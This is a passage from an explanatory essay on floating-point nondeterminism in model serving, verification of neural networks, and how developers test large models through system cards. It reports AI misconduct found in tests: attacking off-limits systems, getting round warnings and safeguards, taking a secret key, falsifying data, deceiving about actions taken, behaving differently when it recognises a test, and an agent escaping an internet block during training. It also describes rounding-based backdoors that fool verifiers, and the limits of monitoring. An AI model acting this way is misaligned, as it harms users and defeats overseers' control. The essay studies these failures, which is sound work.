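Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation, so that they add the numbers for a given token in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

They are slower, however. The company measured the time for 1,000 short texts on one GPU, using the smaller model Qwen3-8B.

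| Version | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Standard serving program | 26 |
| Repeatable, first version | 55 |
| Repeatable, with a better attention kernel | 42 |

The better version still took about 60 per cent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same approach into SGLang, a widely used serving program. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead in SGLang at about 34 per cent.

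Gond and colleagues objected that everybody in a batch pays this price even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. In their test, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests in its normal mode, but only 415 when one of the requests had to be repeatable. Their own system, LLM-42, produced 911. It works as follows:

1. It generates a few dozen tokens in the normal, fast way.
2. It runs the model again on a block of these tokens that always has the same size, so that the order of addition is always the same.
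3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, replaces the one that differs with the token from the second run, and generates the rest again.

The second run takes little compute because it can check many tokens at once and because disagreements are rare. On the worst of eight workloads, with every request repeatable, the system had to recompute 11 per cent of the tokens.

These two methods need not give the same text as each other, because each chooses its own order of addition.

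### Changes that keep the function and changes that do not

The companies that run large models also change the operations to save time and memory. Some of these changes, such as storing attention keys and values, would not affect the output in exact arithmetic. In a transformer's attention, each position has a key, which other positions use to calculate its score, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. In models like GPT-2, a position gathers information only from itself and earlier positions, so the existing keys and values stay the same when the model adds a token, and the server can store them instead of calculating them again.

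On a chip, the result can change depending on whether a kernel handles stored and new positions separately or together. Suppose the kernel adds up blocks of 32 positions, with 80 positions in storage and 48 new ones. It needs five blocks if it handles the two groups separately, three for the stored positions and two for the new ones, but only four if it handles all 128 together. The sums are then grouped differently, so the rounding may differ.

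Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, which changes the function even in exact arithmetic. In the simplest form that Boche and colleagues describe, it rounds every number to a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3, so ReLU(0.33x) becomes ReLU(0.3x). For x = 100, the output falls from 33 to 30. With one byte per weight instead of four, the largest GPT-2 would shrink from about six gigabytes to 1.5.

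In some models, one user's output can also depend on other users' requests. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks (experts). *DiFR* (2025) points out that limits on how many tokens each expert can take may make a token's route depend on the rest of the batch. Where this happens, the output is a function of the whole batch rather than the prompt alone, even in exact arithmetic.

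To check how far a changed model departs from the original, engineers can compare the two models' outputs bit for bit, their test scores or their probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares probabilities because they can shift without changing the text. A common measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the new one, averaged over tokens weighted by their original probabilities. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the changed version gives them 0.52 and 0.48, the divergence is about 0.0008. It is zero only if every token's probability is unchanged.

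Differences of about this size can disrupt training. Thinking Machines Lab trained a language model on mathematics problems, using one program to generate answers and another to adjust the weights. The two programs gave slightly different probabilities for the same weights, with a divergence of around 0.001 in a run that corrected for the mismatch. Without the correction, performance collapsed partway through training. When the company made the programs agree bit for bit, training went smoothly without correction.

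A small average divergence does not rule out a large difference on some untested prompt, just as random tests can miss the fault in network C.

### Networks that were verified in one arithmetic and run in another

Verifiers often reason as if the network used exact arithmetic. Their conclusions may then be false of the network that people run.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a small image classifier change its label for a picture even when a verifier has certified that small changes to the picture won't do so. They dimmed a picture certified as robust until the verifier could only just certify it. They then found the nearby picture that came closest to getting a different label, and tried to change its label by randomly altering its brightness values by less than a millionth. They did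 this for 64 pictures on each of five ways of running the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from one fast method of calculation that rounds less accurately.

They had dimmed the pictures on purpose to bring them close to the limit, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations for unaltered test pictures too.

Someone who can choose a network's weights can use rounding to hide behavior from a verifier. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with a neuron that calculates ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge number such as 2^54. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The verifier added the numbers in another order, lost the 1 to rounding and calculated that the neuron always gives 0. Zombori and colleagues used this neuron in a classifier of handwritten digits as a hidden switch that turns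 on when the top left pixel is brighter than usual, and the verifier did not detect it.

A weight of 2^54 would look suspicious, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers whose weights multiply to the same number. With 50 layers, each weight only has to be about 2. They found that a tiny random change to the weights defeats this attack, but they expected others to be possible.

One response is to verify the code that runs the network, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Another is to include the rounding in the proof. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for a method that bounds how fast a network's scores can change. Suppose the highest score leads the next by 3.2, and this lead can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance from the picture. Within a distance of 0.3, it can shrink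 by at most 3, which leaves at least 0.2, so the label is safe in exact arithmetic. Murray also subtracts the largest possible rounding errors at the picture and anywhere in the region around it. If each is at most 0.05, the label is still safe. If each could be 0.15, the method does not certify the picture.

Murray first tested whether this extra care was necessary. On three ordinary trained classifiers, he searched for certified test pictures that rounding made unsafe, and found none at the usual distances. He then added a million to the output of every neuron in one layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect again in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but float32 numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the finer detail. The change lowered the network's accuracy only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The older method certified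 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those.

Murray's bounds hold for any order in which a chip adds the products, so one proof covers many rounded functions. It certifies fewer pictures as a result, but the reduction was small except on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, where extra measurements made up most of the difference. The theory also requires activation functions that a chip can compute without rounding, which includes ReLU but excludes smooth functions such as tanh. The bounds become too loose when layers are wide and numbers have few digits, which is a serious limitation for large language models.

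### Which function the weights determine

The function can arguably still be known. If we fix the chip, the software, the order of addition and the batch size, the machine computes one exact function, and anyone with the same set-up can run it and get the same bits. The 1,000 identical answers about Feynman support this.

The weights and architecture determine a function over the real numbers, which ordinary chips only approximate for a large model. To determine the function that a machine computes, we also need to know the software and the type of chip. *DiFR* notes that real services often use several of each. Customers usually cannot see these details, and a company can change them without changing the weights.

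No order of addition is the correct one. The 80 answers all came from hardware and software working as designed, so none resulted from a malfunction like the electrical fault that makes the chip return 7. Fixing the order picks one answer by convention. *TAO* (2025) instead checks whether a result lies within a tolerance that allows for normal rounding. On that view, "the model" refers to a set of nearby functions.

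Different machines will usually give very similar probabilities for the token that follows a given text, and the most probable token will usually be the same. Averages over many short answers should also change little, though the accuracy of models that reason at length can shift noticeably. Claims about all inputs are most at risk from these differences, because a single exception makes them false. A proof in exact arithmetic carries over to the machine only if it leaves enough margin for rounding error, which also has to be proved.

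## How developers learn what large models do

The companies that train large models have every weight and can repeat any forward pass, but this does not give them usable knowledge of the whole function. They learn how a new model behaves by testing it, and they publish many of the results in system cards, which are reports that accompany new models and describe their tests, risks and safeguards.

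### Findings from outputs and from activations

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026. Nearly all the card's findings about behaviour come from running the model and judging what it wrote or did. One test used exercises in which the model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI chose the hardest of these and planted a second string in a part of the test system that was easier to attack but off limits. Astra never attacked the forbidden part, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, often did. The table gives this result and three others, all from tests designed to provoke failures.

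| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the off-limits system | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a program that had just refused a command | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a warning such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% |
| Making an unauthorised transaction in a simulated workplace | 38.0% | 6.8% |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve in a single forward pass, without writing out any reasoning. It estimated that Astra solves half of problems rated at 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those rated at 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in the training data. OpenAI has both models' weights, but finding this difference required testing the models on a set of problems.

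OpenAI also found that Astra can control the wording of its chain of thought much better than earlier models when a user asks it to. The company is still investigating the cause.

Other findings depend on access to activations, the intermediate values of a forward pass, and not only to the model's answers. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one such experiment. Researchers ran the model on stories whose characters feel a particular emotion and compared the activations with those for other stories. The difference is a list of numbers that stands for the emotion. Adding lists for pleasant emotions to the activations during a forward pass made destructive actions more common, and adding lists for unpleasant emotions made such actions rarer.

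OpenAI uses Astra's activations to guard against harmful content. While Astra writes an answer, small classifiers check its activations for patterns that tend to precede such content. If they find one, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has judged the content. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because the patterns differ.

Examining activations is still a form of testing, because activations exist only when the network runs on an input. Having the weights lets a developer see more of each run, and change it, but the developer can still examine only a sample of the possible runs. Developers can also misinterpret activations. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos Preview to describe activations in words, but according to the summary, these descriptions may be made up.

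### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had dropped the plan after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission and used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. It was, however, less likely to give up when a task became difficult.

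Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the report did not name the evaluations, and none of these articles gives a failure rate.

OpenAI already knew of these kinds of fault, since the card for GPT-6 Astra described cases in which the model took a secret key from a running service without permission, or changed a safeguard to get its work released. Before testing, OpenAI did not know how often the new weights would lead to such behaviour, or that they would do so more often than the old ones. Both are facts about average behaviour. Jain described the result as a trade-off, and an engineer might well have guessed that a more persistent model would overstep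 its limits more often. But the engineer could not have worked out the rate from that guess, just as no one could have used Salvaggio's principle about prompts to tell a blackmail rate of 84 per cent from one of 8 per cent.

Developers rely on comparisons between models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning properties. The second claim needs fresh tests for each model, because a new model can be worse than the one before it, as GPT-6.1 illustrates.

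### How much a clean series of tests proves

If a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that testers see no failures in n uses drawn at random is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So if n tests find no failures, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
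|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 5,500 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The third row uses a number from the Astra card. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last step of each. A monitoring program rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at this level, or 0.063 per cent, and Sol received 73 on the same tasks. Level 4 means an act that was part of a broader harmful plan, and neither model received a flag at this level. For Astra, that result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 5,500 such acts in 100 million similar tasks.

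Small samples can miss faults. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, Apollo would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification in 100 runs. Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs.

The 3/n limit concerns how often failures happen, so it cannot establish whether any input produces one. A billion different texts might each cause a failure and together make up less than 0.03 per cent of use. OpenAI thinks any deep learning model probably has some universal jailbreaks, which are wordings that get round the safeguards on many different requests. It aims to make them slow and expensive to find, and one part of its automated search for them used about 200,000 hours of computing on graphics chips.

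### When tests are unlike real use

The calculation assumes that each test is an independent draw from the ways people will use the model after release. Developers can only approximate such a sample, and the rate can depend heavily on details of the input.

AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), the model attacked outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use. Other language models simulated the internet, so nobody was harmed. When the institute reworded the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the model attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 per cent). A company that had run only the second version would have had a far better opinion of the model.

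The ranking of two models can change with the choice of test. In OpenAI's tests, Astra respected limits better than Sol, but AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated attacks, as Mint reports. The results do not conflict, because they are averages over different inputs.

After release, the inputs change too. People use a model for things nobody tried before, and attackers adjust their prompts until one works. OpenAI says its simulation with employees' tasks is a better guide to risk inside the company than outside it.

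Some models also behave differently when an input looks like a test. A function can do this without any hidden plan, by giving one kind of output for texts that look like tests and another kind for the rest, as network C does on either side of 1000. OpenAI found remarks about being tested in the models' chains of thought in 9.6 per cent of Astra's simulated tasks, against 0.76 per cent of the original tasks, which several models had carried out in real work. Excluding tasks with such remarks, OpenAI still counted about 57 per cent fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol, so test recognition does not seem to explain that improvement. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of its samples, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that, given this and its short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

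A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and its activations can show signs of this. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports such signs in about 29 per cent of audit scenarios. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns related to being tested or watched, the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions. Deception and attempts to gain power changed little, and misbehaviour stayed below that of two earlier Claude models without suppression. The ordinary test results had therefore been somewhat too favourable, at least for misuse, and discovering this required access to the activations.

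Finally, at this scale another language model usually judges each run. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's graders come largely from the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If a judge misses half the failures, the limit of 3/n applies only to the failures it can detect, and the limit for all failures is 6/n.

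### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Recording only whether each test passed wastes information. A chatbot picks its tokens at random, so a prompt that almost always leads to a refusal may lead to a harmful answer once in a million tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt leads to a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If the behaviour is producing one particular sentence, developers can calculate this probability, however small, from a single forward pass by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens.

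Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these probabilities to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set:

1. Take a set of test prompts, for example 1,000, and find the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each one into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare such a score is among the prompts.
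4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. A straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, it might halve each time.

| Prompts | −ln p for the worst one | Chance of the behaviour on that prompt |
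|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

Someone who asked each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The forecast is that one prompt among 100,000 will produce the behaviour in one in seven of its answers.

To check the method, the team had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, all trying to obtain instructions for making it. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 of the prompts and compared them with the results for up to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to make a forecast about 90,000, the predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one in 86 per cent of cases. Over a wider range of settings, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If these last two figures cover the same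 forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method guessed too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a second experiment, the team used multiple-choice questions to test whether different standing instructions led a model to seek power or avoid being switched off. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average.

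The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold. Popular models answer billions of requests a day, so a developer with 1,000 test prompts would have to extrapolate a millionfold or more. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far but could not check, because that would require running the tests the method is meant to replace. They also assumed that test prompts and real ones come from the same source, and did not study what happens when the sources differ.

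The method also relies on prompts varying gradually from harmless to dangerous, so that the worst test prompts help predict worse ones. If a fault appears only after one exact phrase, and similar phrases show no sign of it, the ten highest scores would not reveal it. Jones and colleagues mention searching directly for bad prompts as an alternative, but note that a search may miss them or find some too rare to matter. Wu and colleagues estimate rare events from a network's weights without test prompts, but this has so far worked only on networks with random weights.

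### The comparison with ordinary software

Engineers rely every day on programs that nobody has tested on every input. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3 × 10^38, and no one has tried more than a tiny fraction of them. If we trust the routine after some tests, why demand more evidence before trusting a neural network?

The reply is right that we can be justified in relying on a function without surveying it. But we trust the adding routine partly because of tests and partly because its code applies the same rule to every digit, which lets a reader argue that a few well-chosen cases represent all the others. We made the same kind of argument about network A, using two cases. For a large trained network we have the code but no such argument, so our trust depends almost entirely on tests.

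An ordinary program is easier to test than a neural network because a programmer wrote each condition for a reason. If a condition gives a discount to customers over 65, the programmer can test it on ages 64, 65 and 66. Nobody chose the point at which a trained neuron switches on, so a tester does not know which cases to try. The number of paths does not explain the difference, because a program with 300 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2^300 paths, as many as an ACAS Xu network has on-off patterns.

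Programmers also divide their work into modules, which they can test and repair separately. If the discount is wrong, they correct one line and have good reason to think that the tax calculation still works. But further training can change any of a network's weights, and improving one kind of behaviour may worsen another, as it did in GPT-6.1, so developers need to retest everything else after each round of training.

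The adding routine also has an exact specification, so it is clear whether a test has failed. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but applying it takes judgement, so a failure rate measured against it is less exact. In one test of whether a model asked before acting, two automatic judges disagreed about which file operation had required confirmation.

These are differences of degree, and much real software is more like the network than the adding routine is. Old business systems contain code that nobody on the staff understands, their written specifications have gaps, and a repair in one place can cause a fault in another. Programs can also detect tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. But people had written that condition on purpose, and others could later find it in the code.

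The same statistics apply to testing a large model and testing an ordinary program. If the tests are our only evidence, ten thousand runs of a payroll program without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.03 per cent.

Engineers who cannot rule out faults in a program usually limit the damage it can do, and developers do the same with large models. OpenAI restricts what its agents can reach, and a second system monitors them in use and can pause a conversation. Nobody can determine what a model will do on every input, so the monitor checks each output as it appears. This check can come too late. On 20 September 2026, according to Mint, an agent that OpenAI was training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later.
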